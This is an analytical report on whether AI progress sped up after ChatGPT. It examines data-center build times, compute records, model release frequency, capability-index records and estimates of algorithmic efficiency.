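Raising the money can take anywhere from no time to most of a year. A company like Google can pay from its own cash, while Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI took nine months from Nadella's email to the announcement. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025 and lenders had put together much of the debt by early 2026. The lenders pay out the $34.5 billion for chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what limits growth in computing power in the near term.

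How long the hardware takes depends on the size of the project. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these rough estimates:

| Investment | Slowest step | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
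| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

GPT-4's hardware falls in the second row. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s, the same type of chip. Buyers of the H100 waited tens of weeks, and in 2023 the chip shortage made faster delivery hard to get at any price.

Installation includes connecting the chips through a reliable network. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results, and none can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so a slow or faulty connection holds up the whole cluster. Microsoft found that the clusters OpenAI needed were larger than anything the chip and network equipment suppliers had tested. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of its new system, and found and fixed some bugs before it trained GPT-4. In its data on construction times, Epoch AI normally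 allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data center, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

The length of a training run follows from its compute and its hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts GPT-4's cluster at 25,000 A100s, which together peak at about 7.5 × 10^18 operations a second. At 30% to 50% utilization, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take

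2.1 × 10^25 / (7.5 × 10^18 × 0.3 to 0.5) = 5.6 to 9.3 million seconds, or 65 to 108 days

This measurement is not independent, because the compute estimate rests on the same kind of information. The figure for Grok 4 is similar, since 246 million H100-hours on about 100,000 H100-equivalents works out to 102 days.

Testing is the stage that a company can shorten simply by deciding to. GPT-4 came out seven months after it finished training. OpenAI wrote that it had spent six of those months on safety work partly because it worried that a race would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. It also asked expert forecasters how the way it released the model would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

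### Four months for Colossus, two years for a gigawatt

xAI moved quickly with Colossus, the data center it built to train Grok 3. It first tried to rent capacity from Oracle, then decided it could move faster with its own chips. It had heard that construction would take two years, but finished in 122 days. According to Epoch AI, the site had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. If the 122 days ended on 2 September, work began in early May, about nine months before Grok 3 came out in February 2025.

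xAI cannot have spent long on testing in those nine months. Grok 3's training used an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 81 to 135 days on 100,000 H100s. Even if training began on 2 September, that leaves only one to three months for everything else before the release. xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them, which may also have sped up construction.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is closer to the usual pace for one-gigawatt projects. A gigawatt is roughly the average power use of Seattle. Building the site takes around two years, a few thousand construction workers and $32 billion for construction and computing equipment. It was planned to start on gas power generated at the site and connect to the grid later. Abilene had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, when Epoch AI expected it to reach a million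 in November. A million would be about 130 times the capacity of GPT-4's cluster. Because such sites open building by building, a developer can start training long before the last building is ready.

Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data center takes 2.1 years to build across the sites it follows. Build times in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, although the shortest was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. All the dates are approximate because they come from satellite images, permits and company statements, which appear at irregular intervals.

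Larger projects should take longer, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though it thinks the added time could plausibly be much shorter. It also expects investors to wait to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to the next, which would slow growth in computing power. So far the largest sites show no such slowdown. In 2025, Meta's Hyperion site was expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

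### The record for the largest data center

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 760,000 in May 2026. Colossus 2 now holds the record with 1.5 million. Sites belonging to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held it in that time.

Power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The remaining growth, about 1.4x a year, comes from getting more computing out of each watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a similar rate, 1.34x a year, for the energy efficiency of leading systems.

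The evidence for earlier years is much thinner. The same study found growth of 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025, and 2.7x for systems owned by companies. The rise from 2.5x to 3.3x may not be an acceleration, because the 2.5x rate describes the ten largest systems at any time, while the 3.3x rate tracks only the largest. The study also covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 44% for Epoch AI's current data on sites.

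Comparing record holders makes the contrast larger. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 V100s. Colossus opened 68 months later with about 29 times Summit's speed, a doubling every 14 months. But Summit was a machine for scientific research, and much larger than anything a company used to train a model at the time, so starting from it makes growth before 2024 look slow.

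A fairer comparison uses only machines that trained well-known language models. Peak speed rose sixfold from GPT-3's cluster to GPT-4's in two to two and a half years, or 2.0x to 2.5x a year. It rose 13-fold from GPT-4's cluster to the first 100,000 chips of Colossus, or roughly 2.6x to 3.2x a year. Both comparisons suggest that the largest sites have grown faster since ChatGPT, though three machines are a weak basis for a trend. They also don't show when growth sped up. Epoch AI's series of sites starts in August 2024, so it misses most of the period in which the change would have occurred.

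### A budget approved in February 2023

Suppose a company reacted to ChatGPT by approving a large budget for computing power on 1 February 2023. The table gives estimates of when the first model trained with that money could have come out. If the company builds a new site, its chips arrive during construction, so they add no extra delay.

| Step | Existing building | New data center | Gigawatt site |
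|---|---|---|---|
| Chip delivery | 6 months | During construction | During construction |
| Construction and power | None | 18 months | 25 months |
| Installation | 1 month | Included | Included |
| Training | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Testing and release | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months |
| Total | 10 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| First model | December 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |

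The first column uses the fastest time for every step. It applies to a company that already has a building with enough power and installs chips as quickly as xAI did when Colossus grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in three weeks. In the last column, training starts only after the whole site is complete. If a start-up still had to raise the money, that could add as much as nine months to any of the totals.

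The Microsoft and xAI timelines fall between the first two columns. In November 2023, ten months after OpenAI announced the $10 billion investment, Microsoft had 14,400 H100s of its next supercomputer for OpenAI running. In May 2024, a Microsoft executive described the system as "just deployed". GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, about 25 months after the investment announcement. Grok 3, the first model from a site built during the race, came out the same month.

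A break caused by new spending should therefore appear in training compute between the end of 2023 and early 2026, most likely around 2025. Some companies had spare buildings and others had to start from empty land, so they would reach the break at different times. This would make the overall change more gradual and harder to detect.

November 2022 is therefore the wrong date to test for this effect. Epoch AI's best-fitting curve with a jump places the break in that month, which is too early for race money to have caused it. Epoch AI's 2024 search for breaks ended in May 2024, so even on the fastest schedule it could include only about five months of models paid for by race money. The long gap between Gemini Ultra's compute record and Grok 3's is consistent with a wait for new data centers, but Grok 3 only brought the largest runs back to roughly the old trend line.

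Series closer to the start of the chain should change sooner. Chip sales did, with their sixfold jump in 2023.

### What companies could change within months

Some responses to a competitor need no new hardware. A company can reassign staff within weeks, as Google did after its "code red" in December 2022. It can also move chips from one team to another. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant diverting scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Gemini Ultra may have been an early response using existing hardware, since Google trained it on chips that had already lost more than half their value.

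Reassigning existing chips can make a company's next model much larger. OpenAI spent roughly a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. A company with that split could double its largest run by moving another tenth over from experiments, and could increase it tenfold at most. This would appear as a jump in the training compute series. Faster growth that lasted for years would still require new chips and data centers to house them.

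Renting chips is just as quick, but the amounts available are small by frontier standards. Google Cloud takes reservations between six hours and three days ahead. A customer can usually get hundreds of chips, or a few thousand at most, for weeks or months. That is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, one-twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

The fastest response is to release a finished model, as Google did with LaMDA. OpenAI also had a finished model when ChatGPT came out, having tested GPT-4 for three months. A company can also shorten testing, which brings a release forward without changing the model's size. Either approach can put several releases within a few months of each other, as in early 2023, but once a company has released its finished models, it has to wait for the next training run.

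## How often new models are released

After the burst of launches in early 2023, OpenAI took almost eight months to release its next main model after GPT-4. The gaps between its releases have since shrunk, and from August 2025 to November 2026 it released a new version about every eight weeks. Release frequency shows the clearest change after ChatGPT of the seven series, but it is the weakest evidence about the technology because each company decides what to call a new model.

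### From one model in two years to one every two months

The table lists new versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models and leaves out their smaller ones. Models released in the same week count as one release. Most dates come from an Epoch AI table of model scores. The dates for the two latest OpenAI models come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

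| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (May) | – |
| 2021 | None | None |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (March) | None |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (September) | Claude 3 (February), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), new Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), GPT-4.1 and o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) |
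| 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 (by mid-September), Opus 5.5 (by early November), Fable 5.2 (November) |

OpenAI took about 22 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and another 12 to reach GPT-4. If GPT-3.5's release is dated from ChatGPT instead, those gaps become 30 months and 3.5 months. The average gap between releases was 4.8 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 1.9 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had no public model before the race, so there is no earlier rate to compare, but its average gap fell from 3.6 months to 1.5 over nearly the same two periods. Both companies therefore sped up almost three years after ChatGPT, OpenAI for the second time.

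Whole-numbered GPT generations show less of a speedup. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the first to fall entirely after ChatGPT's release, was nearly as long as the one before it. Even the latest gap is longer than the roughly 250 days between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

### What counts as a release

Some of the strongest models built before ChatGPT were not released as products at the time. DeepMind described its language models Gopher and Chinchilla in papers in December 2021 and March 2022, and Google described PaLM in April 2022, but neither let the public use them. Three large models in about four months is close to today's pace, although they came from two separate laboratories in the same corporate group. A list of releases omits all three, so part of the rise in release frequency comes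 from companies moving from publishing papers about their models to selling access to them.

Naming practices have changed too. In 2024 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o under one name, in May, August and November, and they gained 0.6 points between them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got its own number for a gain of 0.3 points over GPT-5.3 Codex. If OpenAI had named models this way in 2024, the August and November versions would have counted as two more releases. A name's rank within the range can also change. "Sol" was the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but in GPT-6.2 it is the everyday model below Astra.

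Developers can also release one base model as several products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

Many recent releases mainly lower the price. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI has focused since GPT-6 Astra on offering similar ability for less money, and that it released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, before GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. A count of releases doesn't distinguish cheaper models from more capable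 ones.

Google's record in 2026 shows that a company can release models often while improving them only slightly. It released four versions of Gemini Flash, its fast and cheap model, within 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The first three scored 154.4, 154.1 and 157.1 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship Google had promised for June, had still not been released in early September. In November, commenting on Gemini 4 Neon, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that Google was still accelerating its releases. The model brought a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

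### Counting models above 10^25 FLOP

Counting training runs instead of products avoids most of these problems. GPT-4 was the first model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, so there were no known models above that threshold when ChatGPT came out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts four such models by the end of 2023, 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Epoch AI listed 33 by the middle of that year, but it called ten of those entries speculative and could not rule out another 22 models.

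A rise from zero to 33 in little more than two years looks like a dramatic acceleration, but steady growth would also produce one. Suppose developers release m models a year for every order of magnitude of compute below the largest run, spread evenly, and the largest run grows by s orders of magnitude a year. After t years, a threshold that the largest run has just passed lies s·t orders of magnitude below the frontier, so m·s·t new models a year exceed it. Adding up the years gives

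total above the threshold = ½ · m · s · t²

Kumar and Manning counted the notable models within a factor of ten of the largest training run: 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, an average of 13 a year. With m = 13 and s = 0.7, which is compute growth of 5x a year, the total number of models above a fixed threshold would be about 5 after one year, 18 after two and 41 after three. Because the threshold is fixed, the total rises by more each year even though developers release the same number of models each year and compute grows at a constant rate.

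The same effect will recur at every compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It extends existing trends to project around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It counts a model and its later versions once if they share a training run, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do.

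The number of models near the frontier is more useful for judging acceleration than the number above a fixed compute threshold, and it shows no clear break in late 2022. Kumar and Manning's count of near-frontier models fell from 19 in 2021 to 11 in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown 11% a year since 2010, a trend it calls weak. It also finds a rapid rise from 2019 to 2024, which began well before ChatGPT's release.

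There are signs, however, that the frontier became more crowded in 2024. Twenty models passed 10^25 FLOP that year, all within a factor of five of Gemini Ultra. In 2023, only 11 came within a factor of ten, although the two counts may not use the same list. The formula gives a total of 15 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, 1.8 years after GPT-4's release, but there were 24. New companies such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had entered the field, but the largest training run also stopped growing for 14 months, which gave other developers time to catch up. Once Grok 3 came out, most models were far behind again. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only six, including Grok 3 itself, used at least a tenth of Grok 3's compute.

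### Fewer points per release

A stricter count includes only releases that set a new record for capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to identify these, but its standard data start in 2023, so it can show how the pace has changed since then but not how it compares with the years before ChatGPT.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record did not rise again until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. That difference is tiny compared with GPT-4's 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, so Claude 3 Opus may not have set a record. Five more records followed in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026.

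The next table compares the size of the steps between successive records across the industry and between the main OpenAI releases listed above, whether or not those set a record.

| Series | Steps | Average gap | Average gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry records, March 2023–June 2024 | 4 | 116 days | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Industry records, September 2024–June 2026 | 12 | 53 days | 2.2 points | 14.9 points |
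| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 6 | 146 days | 4.0 points | 9.9 points |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | 6 | 56 days | 1.8 points | 12.0 points |

Across the industry, records now come twice as often and the gains are about twice as large. The largest gain, 6.6 points, is between the first two rows, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

By contrast, OpenAI released models 2.6 times as often from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 as it had before, but each improved on the last by less than half as much on average. Its yearly progress therefore rose by only about a fifth. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5.

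OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave it 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. Including it raises OpenAI's average gain since GPT-5 to 2.3 points per release, or about 15 points per year. That is still less per release than between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but more per year.

By November, Astra's score had risen to 169. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then beat it with 174. It also describes a new scoring method that changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, so the method probably explains only part of Astra's rise. Epoch AI calculates all scores together, and new results for one model can shift the scores of others. A three-point shift is larger than the average gap between records, so any exact count of records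 could easily change.

o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which run an existing model for longer before it answers, set two of the 13 records since September 2024, adding 0.5 and 0.3 points. Without these two, the records are about 64 days apart and the average gain is 2.6 points.

Records are also dated by the model's release, which can come long after the model is finished. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and dating its record from then would make the flat stretch after it 18 months long instead of 12. Companies may also have better models now than the ones they have released, and outsiders can't measure the gap.

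### How cadence can imitate progress

More frequent releases can make progress look faster even when capability rises at a steady rate. Suppose capability rises by 6 points a year for two years. A model scoring 120 is released at the start of the first year, and the next, scoring 126, comes a year later. After that, a new model appears every two months, each scoring one point higher than the last. The daily score of the best available model averages 120 in the first year and 128.5 in the second, a rise of 8.5 points, although underlying capability rose by only 6.

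The extra 2.5 points come from shorter waits between releases. On average, the best public model is six months behind the trend with one release a year, and one month behind with a release every two months. Releasing more often therefore moves the public record forward once, by five months of progress, without making the trend steeper.

Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day. In the example, the interpolated averages are 123 and 129, which gives the true difference of 6 points. Interpolation also stops periods with many records from dominating a fitted curve. Of the five records from March 2023 to June 2024, four fall in the last four months. Those months get four times the weight of the flat year before them if each record is one data point, but the flat year gets about three-quarters of the weight if each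 day is one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested its main finding, that progress has been faster since the arrival of reasoning models, on four versions of its data: one point per record, one point per numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the daily staircase and the daily interpolation. The finding held in all four, so more frequent releases don't account for the acceleration.

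Even after interpolation, a bias remains because every score contains some error. The more models companies release, the more likely one is to set a record by luck. Epoch AI's intervals imply that errors for recent models have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. If eight equally good models had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 2.1 points above their true level on average, which is as large as a typical increase from one record to the next. The real effect is probably smaller, because models are tested on many of the same benchmarks and therefore share some of the same errors.

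The method also makes sudden advances look gradual. It spreads the 6.6-point gain that came with o1-mini across the 84 days before the model's release, when the public had no model that good.

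## Algorithmic efficiency in language models

New models score higher partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Better methods don't require new data centers, so competition could have sped them up sooner than it sped up training compute. In the most direct before-and-after comparison, capability per parameter grew about 50% faster after ChatGPT. But capability per parameter is not the same as algorithmic efficiency, and a discovery made eight months before ChatGPT could explain much of the change.

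### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a year later can match its scores with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has grown 4x. If the developer now uses the new methods in a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the result is as good as the old methods would have achieved with 1.2 × 10^25. That larger figure is the run's effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

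In the example, effective compute has grown 12-fold, which is 3x from the larger run multiplied by 4x from better methods. Calling the 4x gain "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because it also includes gains from better training data.

### A halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a standard set of texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and its training data:

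loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants. To this the researchers added progress over time, by letting each parameter and each token count for more every year. For tokens,

effective D = D × e^(b·(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ a reference year and b the yearly rate of progress. Parameters have their own rate. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

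The study's actual result was also a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The version Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference kept the central estimate but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

This model cannot show whether the rate of progress changed in 2022, because it assumes each rate is constant across all years. If progress had run at 2x a year until the end of 2022 and 6x a year afterward, the model would have estimated a single rate between the two, probably close to 2x, because only the last year of data would have differed.

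Ho and colleagues tested a variant in which the rate could change once, at the start of a chosen year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other dates made little difference. They tested no date near ChatGPT's release, and their data included at most a year of models after it. They also called their approach "statistically under-powered", so it could have missed a moderate change even at the dates they tested.

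### Capability per parameter before and after ChatGPT

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, did make the comparison. They measured density, which they defined as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / actual parameters

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To find the equivalent reference size, the researchers trained small reference models and worked out how loss falls with size. They then used larger models to link loss to benchmark scores, which let them convert a model's score into a reference size.

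Their main analysis covers five benchmarks and 29 open models, beginning with Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023. The highest density doubled every 95 days. To include earlier years, they used one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and fitted separate lines before and after ChatGPT's release. The logarithm of density rose by 0.0048 a day before the release and 0.0073 a day after it, which is 52% faster. The doubling time therefore fell from 144 days to 95, and annual growth rose from about 5.8x to 14x.

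The earlier slope is the weak point. Xiao and colleagues present the comparison without giving the number of models on each side or an interval for either slope. Their main analysis starts with Llama-1 because most earlier open models could not achieve meaningful scores on the benchmarks. Random guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, and near that level the curve from loss to score is almost flat. A difference of one or two points there corresponds to a large difference in estimated size, so a single weak model near the start could change the slope substantially.

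The date of the split is also an assumption, because the researchers chose ChatGPT's release instead of searching for the date that best fits the data. If growth had changed in the spring of 2022, or only in 2024, lines fitted separately to the data before and after November 2022 could still have different slopes. The later line also begins with models like Llama-1, which came out less than three months after ChatGPT, too soon for the race to have influenced it much.

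A later version of the study, in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, covers 51 open models up to April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that density doubled every 3.5 months and repeats the claim of a speed-up after ChatGPT. A doubling time of 3.5 months corresponds to a slope of about 0.0065 a day. That would be a speed-up of 36% over the earlier 0.0048, instead of 52%, though the two slopes come from different sets of benchmarks.

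Xiao and colleagues suggest that density grew faster because ChatGPT attracted investment and because more good open models became available, many of them small enough for researchers with few chips to use. They did not test either explanation. They warn that some developers include benchmark-like material in their training data, which inflates scores. If this became more common as competition grew, it would look like faster progress.

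The larger problem is that density can rise without any saving in training compute. The researchers attribute most of its growth to more and better data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, which takes almost 11 times as much compute for a model of the same size. Density counts this extra training entirely as a gain because it compares every model with a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

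Density growth also depends on what the benchmark tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measures how well 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026 recall facts. Accuracy at a given model size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if density on this test had doubled every 3.5 months. All these models came out after ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether the trend changed in 2022. They suggest, however, that small models have improved much more at reasoning than at storing facts.

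### Chinchilla came eight months before the race

In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from Google's DeepMind, changed the standard advice on how to spend training compute. DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. It concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tests.

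The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7. With the formula from the estimation of training compute, the best use of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP follows from

6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10^23, so N = 5.1 × 10^10

OpenAI would have done better to use GPT-3's training compute on a model less than a third of its size, with 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens.

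Ho and colleagues calculate that the new rule cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time. This was a one-off reduction. The rule had a larger effect on density. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same training compute, so density rose more than fourfold.

The timing makes the effect of Chinchilla hard to separate from that of the race. Developers had planned most of the large models of 2020 to 2022 before they knew the rule, while anyone who started a model in 2023 could use it. Comparing models from before and after ChatGPT therefore also roughly compares models from before and after Chinchilla. Because developers adopted the rule at different times and later went well beyond it, the discovery could have made density rise faster for several years instead of causing a single jump.

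Developers exceeded Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters because it minimizes only training compute. A company also pays each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares two models of equal quality that each process 200 billion tokens for users. One follows Chinchilla, with 7 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens, and the other has 5.4 billion parameters and 367 billion training tokens. The smaller model takes 2.6% more compute to train but 2.6% less for training and use combined. Its density is 30% higher, while its algorithmic efficiency, measured by training compute, is slightly lower.

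Meta took this approach with Llama in 2023. Llama's developers put the cost of running a model first, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models deliberately overtrained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as in the Llama 3 series, has about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, more than 90 times Chinchilla's ratio.

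The race probably contributed here. Running costs matter far more for a chatbot with millions of users than they did for a model that existed mainly in a paper, so developers had a new reason to build the smallest model that could do a job. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But prices also reflect hardware and profit margins, and a company can make its models smaller without finding a more efficient way to train them.

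### Estimates from 1.6x to 60x a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, measures efficiency with a simpler formula than the 2024 study:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding those that learned from a larger model, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

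The result depends heavily on k, because the less compute helps, the more of any improvement the formula attributes to better methods. The first two Llama families give 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the researchers don't know why. Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is 1x to 50x. They also tracked the models with the highest b at any time, whether or not these were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

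The training compute needed to match an existing model can fall much faster than methods at the frontier improve, because developers who are catching up can copy what worked and learn from the leading models' answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line to their compute. The median slope is a 16x reduction a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgment, gives 60x.

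Such trend lines often rest on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold efficiency gain, or more than 200 million-fold.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training their own models with old and new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for methods from 2012 to 2023 and extrapolated the results to larger runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes and collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Both found much slower progress than studies comparing models on the market.

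| Study | What it compares | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, methods and data of 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to large runs, methods of 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8x–5.3x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6x (1x–50x) |
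| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods | 9x (3x–40x) |
| MIRI | Models catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x |

### Scale, data and distillation

Some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design most language models used before 2017. In their smaller experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a factor of about 350.

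The total efficiency gain over the whole period is 3,360x at that scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352x, Chinchilla's rule 3.7x and the other changes studied about 2.6x. Most of the measured progress therefore came from making larger models with the transformer, introduced in 2017, and Chinchilla's rule, from 2022. The exact figures are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the result is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

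Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers adopt a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters, and keep making the models larger. Efficiency then grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary transformer the gain stays at about 2x, which is zero growth.

If training compute had started to grow faster after ChatGPT, measured efficiency would have too, even without any new discoveries. But compute grew at roughly its old pace, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a break in efficiency growth in late 2022.

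Better data explains another part of the disagreement. Patel and Han found that, at 10^19 FLOP, replacing OpenWebText (2019) with UltraFineWeb (2025) reduced the compute needed by 12x, while switching from GPT-2's training recipe to OLMo 2's reduced it by 3.7x. OpenWebText held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb draws on far more of the web and selects text with a model trained to identify what improves performance. Together, the two changes reduced the compute needed by about 15x over six years, less than their separate effects would suggest.

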